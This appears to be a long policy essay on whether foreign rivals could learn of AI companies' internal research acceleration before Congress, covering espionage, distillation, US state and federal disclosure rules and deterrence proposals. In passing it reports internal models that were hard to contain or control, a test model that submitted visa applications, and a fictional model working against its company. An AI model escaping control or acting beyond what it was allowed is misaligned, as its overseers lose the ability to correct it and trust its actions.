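Feith's warning about data centers mainly concerns sabotage. He fears that China could remotely manipulate Chinese-made power equipment inside them and destabilize the electric grid. He also notes that a trusted supplier may have close ties to China, such as Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that builds AI servers and has long had large operations in China. Someone inside such a supplier could presumably report on orders, which would show an AI company's plans to expand before the buildings went up. Feith does not say that this has happened.

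Contractors with access to a model can learn more than equipment suppliers. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. It later investigated a report that members of a private online group were using the model through a contractor's system. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company found no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's system or affected its own. If the report was right, a rival with the same access could have learned what Mythos could do without stealing the weights. But like stolen weights, such access shows how good a model is, not how quickly the company is building the next one.

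### Copying released models

Distillation here means asking a powerful model many questions and using its answers to train another model to imitate it. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) calls this the "mass IP theft of the AI age" when a company does it without permission. American companies forbid it in their terms of service, but Lohn told the commission that it is unclear whether distillation violates laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

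There is much more public evidence of distillation than of stolen weights. According to Mahmood, the Chinese company DeepSeek probably used only a few accounts and a few thousand answers in its early attempts. Anthropic later reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to another Chinese company, MiniMax. After an investigation that began in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee reported that federal investigators had also found major Chinese developers using false accounts and intermediaries to collect answers from American models.

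People who distill a released model can learn from its answers what it can do, such as how well it writes code or plans an experiment. They cannot question a model the company keeps for internal use, and the answers do not show how long the company took to build the released one or how much of the work AI did.

A rival could estimate how fast a company's public products are improving by comparing each release with the last. American researchers, journalists and legislative staff can do the same with an ordinary account. Distillation therefore gives a foreign state hardly any advantage over domestic overseers in judging how fast a company is progressing, even if it saves the state's own companies a lot of money.

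Copying public releases could give a rival false confidence. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones, and Mahmood puts the gap at about seven months. These comparisons cannot include models that nobody outside a company has tested. If an American company's internal research sped up while its releases continued at the old pace, a Chinese company copying the releases would seem to be keeping up while falling behind.

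Mahmood argues that the steady gap between American and Chinese companies is a sign of distillation, since independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A lasting shortage of advanced chips might also keep Chinese companies a fairly constant distance behind. If Mahmood is right, the pattern suggests that these companies depend on American releases, not that they know what is happening before a release.

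A rival can also match a withheld model without knowing much about it. The House committees cite an American developer's report in September 2026 that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu's result suggests that Chinese developers were by then only a short time behind in this field, but it does not show whether Zhipu or the Chinese government had inside knowledge of Anthropic.

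### Warnings and evidence

American officials and outside experts warned Congress repeatedly in 2026 that foreign spies were targeting AI companies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies." H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, thought American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which reported on the hearing, mentions earlier Chinese thefts of military aircraft data and accusations of distillation, but no confirmed theft of an AI company's internal research plans. The witnesses were making a reasonable prediction based on China's motives and its record in other industries.

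Many of the people giving these warnings also want something from Congress. Feith argues for stricter export controls, and Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, wants the government to create stronger AI offices. When the Justice Department announced the arrest of the OpenAI engineer, the director of national intelligence used the occasion to praise President Trump for creating a "Super Intelligence Force." AI companies want the government's help against Chinese competitors that copy their products. But after a breach, they have an incentive to understate how much they lost, because admitting it could alarm customers and investors.

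Mahmood told the House committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. He took this from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI. The claim is hard to check because his testimony does not identify a company, a stolen model or a date. He also repeated a joke from the report, in which researchers at one company said it should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because everything it did was probably being spied on. The joke suggests that they had little faith in the company's security, but it does not prove a theft.

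Lohn was more cautious about what China wants. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to spread cheap ones good enough for most uses. A government with that strategy has less reason to spy on the pace of American research. But he thought China's reasons to steal were growing, because the best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks and their developers hold long lists of unfixed software flaws.

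None of these hearings, criminal cases or reported breaches shows that a foreign state knows how fast an AI company's internal research is moving. A jury found that Ding had stolen secrets to benefit China, but the papers he took concerned data centers and are now several years old. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed the kind of internal communications that could reveal the pace of research, but no public evidence shows that the intruders worked for a foreign government.

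This lack of evidence does not mean that foreign governments are ignorant. In August 1945 the American public had no evidence of Soviet spies at Los Alamos either. Some legislators may also know more than they can say. The House committees received classified briefings during their investigation, and their report has a classified annex.

Feith also raises the possibility that Beijing might notice an important company before Washington does. He says the US government has no systematic way to recognize when a startup's technology has become valuable enough for foreign spies to want it, while China is looking for such companies. His warning applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which American officials already know are important, than to a smaller company that made a breakthrough in automating its research and told nobody. American officials might have no reason to ask about the company, but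 a foreign service already recruiting engineers in the industry could hear of the breakthrough from one of them.

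## What legislators and the public can learn about AI companies' internal progress

To find out how fast an AI company's research is moving, legislators and the public depend on what the law makes the company report, what it chooses to publish and what its employees tell reporters. A congressional committee can also subpoena records, but only if it knows there is something to ask for. Members of Congress cannot recruit the company's engineers or break into its network, as foreign spies might. The executive branch can learn more, because some companies let federal officials test models before release.

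| Source of information | Executive officials | Legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Confidential quarterly summaries, sent to state agencies | Some reports, if California officials pass them on | Safety policies, and reports on released models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to models near release, if companies agree | No publicly known briefing | A leaked outline of the framework |
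| White House accord | Planned warnings about incidents | Same as the public | A list of promises and dates |
| Company publications | Same as the public | Same as the public | Figures the companies select |

### State laws on internal deployment

California enacted a law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares American and European rules as of January 2026, finds that the two laws treat internal use almost identically. Each requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send state officials a confidential summary of these assessments every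 quarter.

The public learns less, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company must therefore publish a report when it releases a new model, but not when its own staff start using one.

Even the officials who receive the confidential summaries may learn little about how much AI is speeding up a company's research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what companies must disclose about internal deployment. A company could describe its precautions against a dangerous model without mentioning that its research now moves twice as fast. The state also cannot independently check a summary, because neither law requires companies to hand over the test results behind it.

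Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally," but neither defines "extensively." Staff may try a model on a few experiments, then rely on it more each week, without anyone making a decision that triggers the review. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to report. The next quarterly summary should cover it, but AI acceleration makes this delay a bigger problem, since a company that doubles its pace makes twice as much progress between summaries.

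California officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, and New York officials may pass them to other government bodies. What a legislator learns can therefore depend on whether an agency decides to share it. New York also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to question, but not which models those companies use internally. Only large developers must submit the quarterly summaries, so a startup that secretly automated its research might not have to report anything to the state.

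Companies must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must say whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports could reveal an unreleased model that had caused an incident, but companies would not have to report that their research had sped up as planned.

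Kwon and Casper acknowledge that stricter rules would be hard to write. When a model helps build its successor, the company is using it for real work and testing it at the same time. A rule that treated every such test as deployment could burden ordinary research.

### What European regulators might see

The European Union's AI Act probably covers more of companies' internal AI use than the American state laws do. It applies to systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. It also treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once the company builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most models in regular internal use in the EU, although nobody has tested this reading. The act might not cover a model that staff use only in California.

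Companies that sign the act's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also give regulators a detailed report on each model they place on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, this report has to describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models, so it could contain much more information about AI acceleration than a state risk summary.

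Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level safety framework for a model that stays inside the company, because the code requires the detailed report only when a model is placed on the market. But they also think internal use can count as placing a model on the market, in which case the detailed report should be due as well. Until the question is settled, companies can choose the narrower reading.

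The reports would go to European officials rather than to an American company's domestic overseers, so a regulator in Brussels could know more about an American laboratory than a member of Congress does.

### The federal framework that companies saw and the public did not

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days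 before releasing it to selected outside partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

Federal officials had tested unreleased models before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a government standards institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

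On Monday, August 3, the White House announced that it had finished its AI framework on time. It would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Five senators wrote that day asking for a public version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and on Tuesday officials went through the framework with staff from invited companies.

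Some of the contents leaked within days. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework covered closed models, whose weights their developers do not publish, if they had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible rather than early versions.

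Axios reported that the benchmarking process and the threshold for covering a model are both classified. But the order does not classify the framework, so the White House is withholding an unclassified document. Officials can show it to company staff who have no security clearance, and they could give it to senators just as easily. Citizens can request it under the Freedom of Information Act from the agencies that wrote it, and the agencies would need grounds other than classification to refuse.

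A White House official defended the decision by saying that although some material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The remark shows that officials made a choice, but it includes no example of harm from publication. Details of how the government stores borrowed models could plausibly help an intruder, but officials could remove those passages and publish the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that they could keep the technical tests classified and still publish a simpler measure, such as a computing threshold, so developers would know whether the government was reviewing them.

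Officials had already accepted some risk of a leak when they showed the framework to several companies. It is harder to tell whether they were avoiding legislators, because the White House would not say who had seen the document, and some members of Congress may have seen it privately.

The White House faced pressure from several directions to publish its framework for testing AI models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies had been sued and that the group Protect Democracy had criticized how little the government had revealed about its tests. A few days later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right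 asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the White House had not published it.

Two Democratic senators wrote again in October to ask how much influence the industry had had over the framework. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, described their letter as part of a sustained push for answers, which suggests the August letter had not settled the matter. The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

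Publication would make the government's reviews easier to judge, but it would reveal little about AI acceleration, because the reviews test what a model can do in a cyberattack. Officials have also asked for models that are nearly ready for release, so a series of such tests would show little more about the pace of research than public releases do. To learn more, the government would need to see models when a company's staff started using them, or see the company's research records. A company that never planned to release a model would have no release date from which to count the 30 days.

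### Promises to the White House

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement in September, when Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. In October, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, formally began work.

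One of the task force's leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. Its first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), although its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The warnings would go to the executive branch and, like the state incident reports, would concern things that had gone wrong.

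The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a list of them agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

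An auditor with access to research records could learn more about AI acceleration than any official now knows. Whether legislators or the public would benefit depends on what the auditor is allowed to publish. The only commitment on the list that involves an announcement is for each company to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31.

### What companies publish by choice

The public's best information about AI acceleration comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself* in June 2026. The company has also said that Mythos Preview raised staff productivity fourfold on average, a statement cited by Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic's models did not necessarily improve four times as fast, because researchers who write code more quickly may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. METR estimated the company's speedup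 at only about twofold.

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave a record of the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For a test text of N pieces, the usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

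where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that always gave the right piece a 50 percent chance would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 90 percent would have a loss of about 0.11. Perplexity expresses the same thing as the number of equally likely choices the model seems to face, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

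The record covered 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the results by release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

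This is a large change, but the second line is based on less than a year of releases. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI could have lowered the loss with more computing power, better data or better training methods, and people could have found those methods without much help from AI. More computing power alone is an unlikely explanation. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the one before, so METR would have expected progress to slow down. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who thought that much of the acceleration in AI research came from using computing power more efficiently, but who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for deciding how fast AI development should go.

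The public learned of the February break about nine months later, when OpenAI published the figures. The knowledge lag can't be calculated, because nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows whether or when a rival learned of the change. Nine months is also only an approximate measure of the public's delay, because OpenAI can measure a model's loss before releasing it and may have seen the first sign of the change before February. But it may also have needed results from several models to be sure that the change was a trend and not one unusually good model. Congress had no published figures before November, though OpenAI may have told some officials or legislators privately.

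Pachocki wrote that publishing the measurements "took some consideration" because they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He decided that the need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed this disadvantage. OpenAI gave up some of its advantage over rivals by publishing, but American voters could read the figures on the same day as foreign governments, without anyone having to steal them first.

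Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing "more than Anthropic did." Anthropic let METR see private evidence, while OpenAI published figures that anyone could analyze.

Charnock and colleagues propose more regular disclosures. Companies would report what share of their internal computing goes to models they use for research, which tasks those models do, how long the models work without human direction and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also report scores on tests of research skill after every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. With a few such reports, an outsider could follow AI acceleration as it happens.

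Under the proposal, disclosing a sudden shift of computing power toward internal research could reveal a company's strategy, and it might push competitors to speed up too. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let companies publish rounded or delayed figures and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. The public would get less precise information but would still learn that acceleration was under way. However, as long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop publishing when the figures matter most.

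### What employees reveal

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back.

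The article reported a large gap between released and unreleased models but gave no measure of it. Employees can know their own team's work well without knowing how fast the whole company is progressing, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, the public would lose information as well as products. The state laws require public reports only on released models, and the federal review takes place shortly before a release. The European code's detailed reports might also stop, depending on how regulators interpret the code.

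California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who raise concerns. A large developer must let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on its investigation. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," which includes people on a safety team but might not cover a researcher who noticed that AI was now doing most of her team's work. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. They also warn that even a protected employee has to recognize that something matters to regulators and accept a risk to her career.

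### The bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI before it and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much the regulator would see.

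Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the least demanding of the bills, would have independent organizations test models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers and would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. A rule that applies at release would not by itself tell the regulator about a model that a company kept for its own research.

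The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. An evaluator who tested each new model before researchers started using it could tell how quickly the models were improving. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require it to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

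An earlier bill shows why evaluators inside companies would matter. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a company's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper found that the bill's main penalty was a ban on releasing a model, which would not affect a company that had no plans to release it. The department would also have to know which company to ask, while a permanent evaluator inside the company would not have to guess that a secret model existed.

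Under all of these bills, an executive agency would receive the new information first. Legislators would see it only if the final law required the agency to report to them, or if they asked for it. The covert-action law, which requires presidents to notify the intelligence committees of secret operations, does not cover a private company's research. The 2025 bill would require annual updates to Congress. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Neither requirement would ensure that Congress learned between annual updates that a company's research had sped up.

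The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. Even if Trump signed it that January, those measures would not start until July 2028.

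## Would concealed AI acceleration repeat the pattern?

Until a new federal law takes effect, a company could speed up its research without telling any legislator, and a foreign intelligence service might find out.

Any fact about the acceleration could be known only to the rival, only to the domestic overseers, to both, or to neither. All four have happened before. Early in 1943 Soviet intelligence knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb, but Congress as a whole did not. In the spring of 1956 two senators knew about the planned U-2 flights, and from that July Moscow knew about the flights too. During the Second World War neither Germany nor the British public knew that Britain was reading Enigma messages.

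A foreign government can read anything that American voters can read, so publishing a fact can let the public catch up with what a rival knows but cannot put the public ahead. Legislators can know something a rival doesn't, but only if someone briefs them in confidence.

The table gives the likeliest outcome at each level of knowledge, taking Congress as a whole as the overseer.

| Level of knowledge | Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 | A company that announced nothing |
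|---|---|---|
| That research is accelerating | Both know | Neither at first, then perhaps only the rival |
| What the acceleration is for | Both know | Both could guess once they knew of it |
| How large it is | Both have rough published figures, and the rival may have better ones | Only the rival if it has a source close to the research, otherwise neither |
| How it works | Neither knows much, though the rival may have fragments | The same |

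The old pattern is most likely to return in the third row. A well-placed employee could tell a rival how fast the research is going, but no law requires the company to tell Congress. A rival might also learn the method before Congress does, but that would matter less for oversight because legislators can decide whether a company should slow down without seeing its training code.

### Why a rival could know first

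Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the pattern will probably repeat. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects the leaders of a company with AGI to wait longer while they use it to automate their research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government that might stop them.

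In Kokotajlo's account, the project's leaders would still tell the president, because he could shut it down if he first heard about it from a whistleblower. A president already in on the secret would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each might leak, so only a few dozen people would judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, so the secrecy would mainly keep Americans ignorant.

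His argument about how much openness would give away depends heavily on that last step. He supports it with the Manhattan Project, and he is right that Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than Congress did. But one precedent cannot show that Beijing has sources on the right research teams today, and no public evidence shows it either. If Beijing has no such sources, openness would give away more than he assumes. Whether or not Beijing has spies, he argues, much of what he wants companies to publish, such as their arguments that a system is safe, would not help a rival build one faster. He once opposed openness because he thought it would speed up the race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

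*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that decides in January 2027 not to release a model that triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Only the model's immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen federal officials and Chinese spies know what the model can do. By March, a successor has raised the speedup to fourfold. OpenBrain doesn't tell British government testers, because it promised to show them models before "deployment", which it defined as release outside the company.

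OpenBrain announces AGI in July and sells a weaker version of its model. By August, Beijing has heard of the plans for a newer model, Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas only in October, after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company.

The spies in the scenario are invented, so they are not evidence of real ones, but the scenario does show how a rival could learn about an AI acceleration before Congress does without anyone breaking a disclosure law. The gap in OpenBrain's promise to Britain resembles the one in the California and New York laws. Some of the scenario's numbers have also held up. It has AI doubling OpenBrain's pace by about the end of 2026, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although the two figures measure somewhat different things.

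Spies also have a growing reason to steal unreleased models. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a country that steals a model after its release will still be behind the leader. To catch up, it must steal the model while it is still internal. As models get better at AI research, thieves gain more by taking them and companies gain more by keeping them from competitors. Delaney and Acharya describe policymakers as "flying blind" about such models. They also report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Someone who noticed the leak could have tried those models without recruiting a spy.

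Automation could make AI acceleration easier to hide from everyone. Kokotajlo notes that a company whose AI systems do most of the research needs to tell fewer people about it. That would leave foreign intelligence services with fewer people to recruit and Congress with fewer potential whistleblowers. Historians have identified only four Soviet sources among the thousands of people at Los Alamos, so a group of 40 researchers might contain none.

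### Why the rival might be no better informed

AI companies publicize much of their progress because they need customers, investors and recruits. Delaney and Acharya open their essay on hidden models with an OpenAI system that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition months before its planned release. But that system was at most a shallow secret, because the public already knew about it from worldwide news coverage of its result.

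Researchers disagree about whether companies will keep their best research models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, most from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

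Those who expected internal use mostly reasoned that a company would not want to help its competitors, or that it could earn more by using scarce computing power for its own research. Those who disagreed pointed to the cost of holding back a product while raising billions of dollars from investors. A startup founder said that "people overrate the chances that they will be kept secret and internal." Interviewees also mentioned insider leaks and the industry's habit of boasting.

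These answers are weaker support for a secret acceleration than they first appear. The researchers generally used "internal" to mean that a company would not sell the model, not necessarily that it would hide the model from the government. A company can also keep a model off the market while saying publicly how much it helps, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The sample was also small and not random. The study invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted.

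A rival may also fail to notice the acceleration. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there did not believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a self-sustaining loop. Intelligence officers who shared that view might not look for signs of acceleration, and leaders who shared it might ignore a correct report. But this was one professor's impression in 2025, and it is weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence officers think now.

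The United States has been caught off guard in the same way. Jason Ross Arnold recalls in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built unusually cheaply. American agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. Their analysts may have known more than the officials did, but any warnings would have been of little use if they didn't reach someone who could act on them.

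If a company announces nothing, both foreign rivals and Congress may therefore be unaware of its AI acceleration, especially in the first months. That should give Congress little comfort, because a rival can keep looking for a source, while legislators who suspect nothing have no reason to ask.

### Where the historical comparison is weakest

The U-2 flights and the bombing of Cambodia are poor comparisons for concealed AI acceleration, because an AI company's research does nothing to a rival that the rival could detect from home. The atomic bomb project is a better comparison, but a rival without people inside the AI project might learn nothing.

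Unlike a government, a company hides its work mainly from other companies, many of which are in the same country and hire from the same group of engineers. It also cannot classify its research. An engineer who told a senator how fast her team was moving might lose her job or be sued, but she would not be revealing a state secret unless the government had stepped in. For this reason, companies probably leak more than the Manhattan Project did, and their leaks often reach the press first.

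The motives partly overlap, however. The executives in Kokotajlo's scenario fear that the government will stop them, much as the leaders of the Manhattan Project feared that Congress would cut off their money. If a company let the White House in on the secret, officials could add the state's reasons for silence to the company's.

Tacit collusion, in which rivals silently keep a shared secret from the public, fits the AI case badly because it requires both governments to know the secret, and Washington might not know about the acceleration. Even if both knew and Beijing stayed silent, it would more likely be protecting its sources than trying to keep a conflict limited. Beijing might even prefer exposure. In *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts help inflame the American public once the story is out. In 1977 the Soviet Union exposed South Africa's nuclear test site because it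 had little to lose. A rival that wanted to slow an American company could likewise tell a newspaper, and Congress would then learn of the acceleration from a foreign state.

### Deterrence that depends on spying

One proposal for preventing a dangerous AI race relies on rivals knowing about each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, might be able to dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to success, perhaps beginning with cyberattacks and ending with strikes on data centers. If every country expected this, each would have a reason to hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives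 a similar account and suggests that such threats may be the default.

The proposal's main trigger is what *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. AI acceleration could lead to this, so anyone trying to deter it would need to know how far the acceleration had gone.

Critics doubt that rivals would detect concealed AI acceleration. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable and the other side can see the missiles coming. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not precisely define the act that would justify sabotage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers can observe each other's progress,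 and lists this among the first limits to the nuclear comparison.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. A government might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might monitor the rival's chips and data centers but miss an improvement in its algorithms. He adds that spying to check on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal it, so monitoring could itself increase tensions.

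Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to discuss where the limits lie and to inspect each other's data centers to reduce mistakes. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to react. They are right that the danger exists without their proposal, but it still needs inspection methods that barely exist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most verification methods needed years of research. They thought outward signs such as power use would probably not reveal what a data center was doing if its operator wanted to hide it.

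The threat of sabotage influences only people who know about the project that might provoke it. A president and a company's executives could weigh the benefits of a secret project against the risk of an attack, but a Congress that knew less than the rival could not. Its members might first hear of the project when a cyberattack disabled a data center, much as Congress learned of the U-2 when one was shot down. They would then have to debate retaliation before they had debated the project.

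An inspection agreement on AI might give a foreign government a formal right to see inside American data centers while most of Congress had none. Something similar happened with spy satellites. A treaty with Moscow protected them six years before a president confirmed to Americans that they existed. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving the relevant committees of Congress everything it gave the foreign inspectors.

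### An invented example of a seven-month lag

Suppose an AI company's research begins to run at four times its former speed. A rival learns this in March from an employee, and the legislature learns it in October. The knowledge lag is seven months, which sounds short beside the U-2 case, where the lag for Congress as a whole was 46 months. But the company has not spent those seven months working at its old pace. In terms of that pace,

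progress during the lag = speed × length of lag = 4 × 7 = 28 months.

A legislator who still assumed the old pace in October would expect seven months of progress since March and would be 21 months out of date.

The result depends entirely on the assumed speed.

| Research speed compared with before | Progress during a seven-month lag, in months at the old speed |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 7 |
| 2 times | 14 |
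| 4 times | 28 |
| 10 times | 70 |

The company would need to work at about 6.6 times its old speed to make 46 months of progress in seven. At four times the old speed, the same progress would take 11.5 months.

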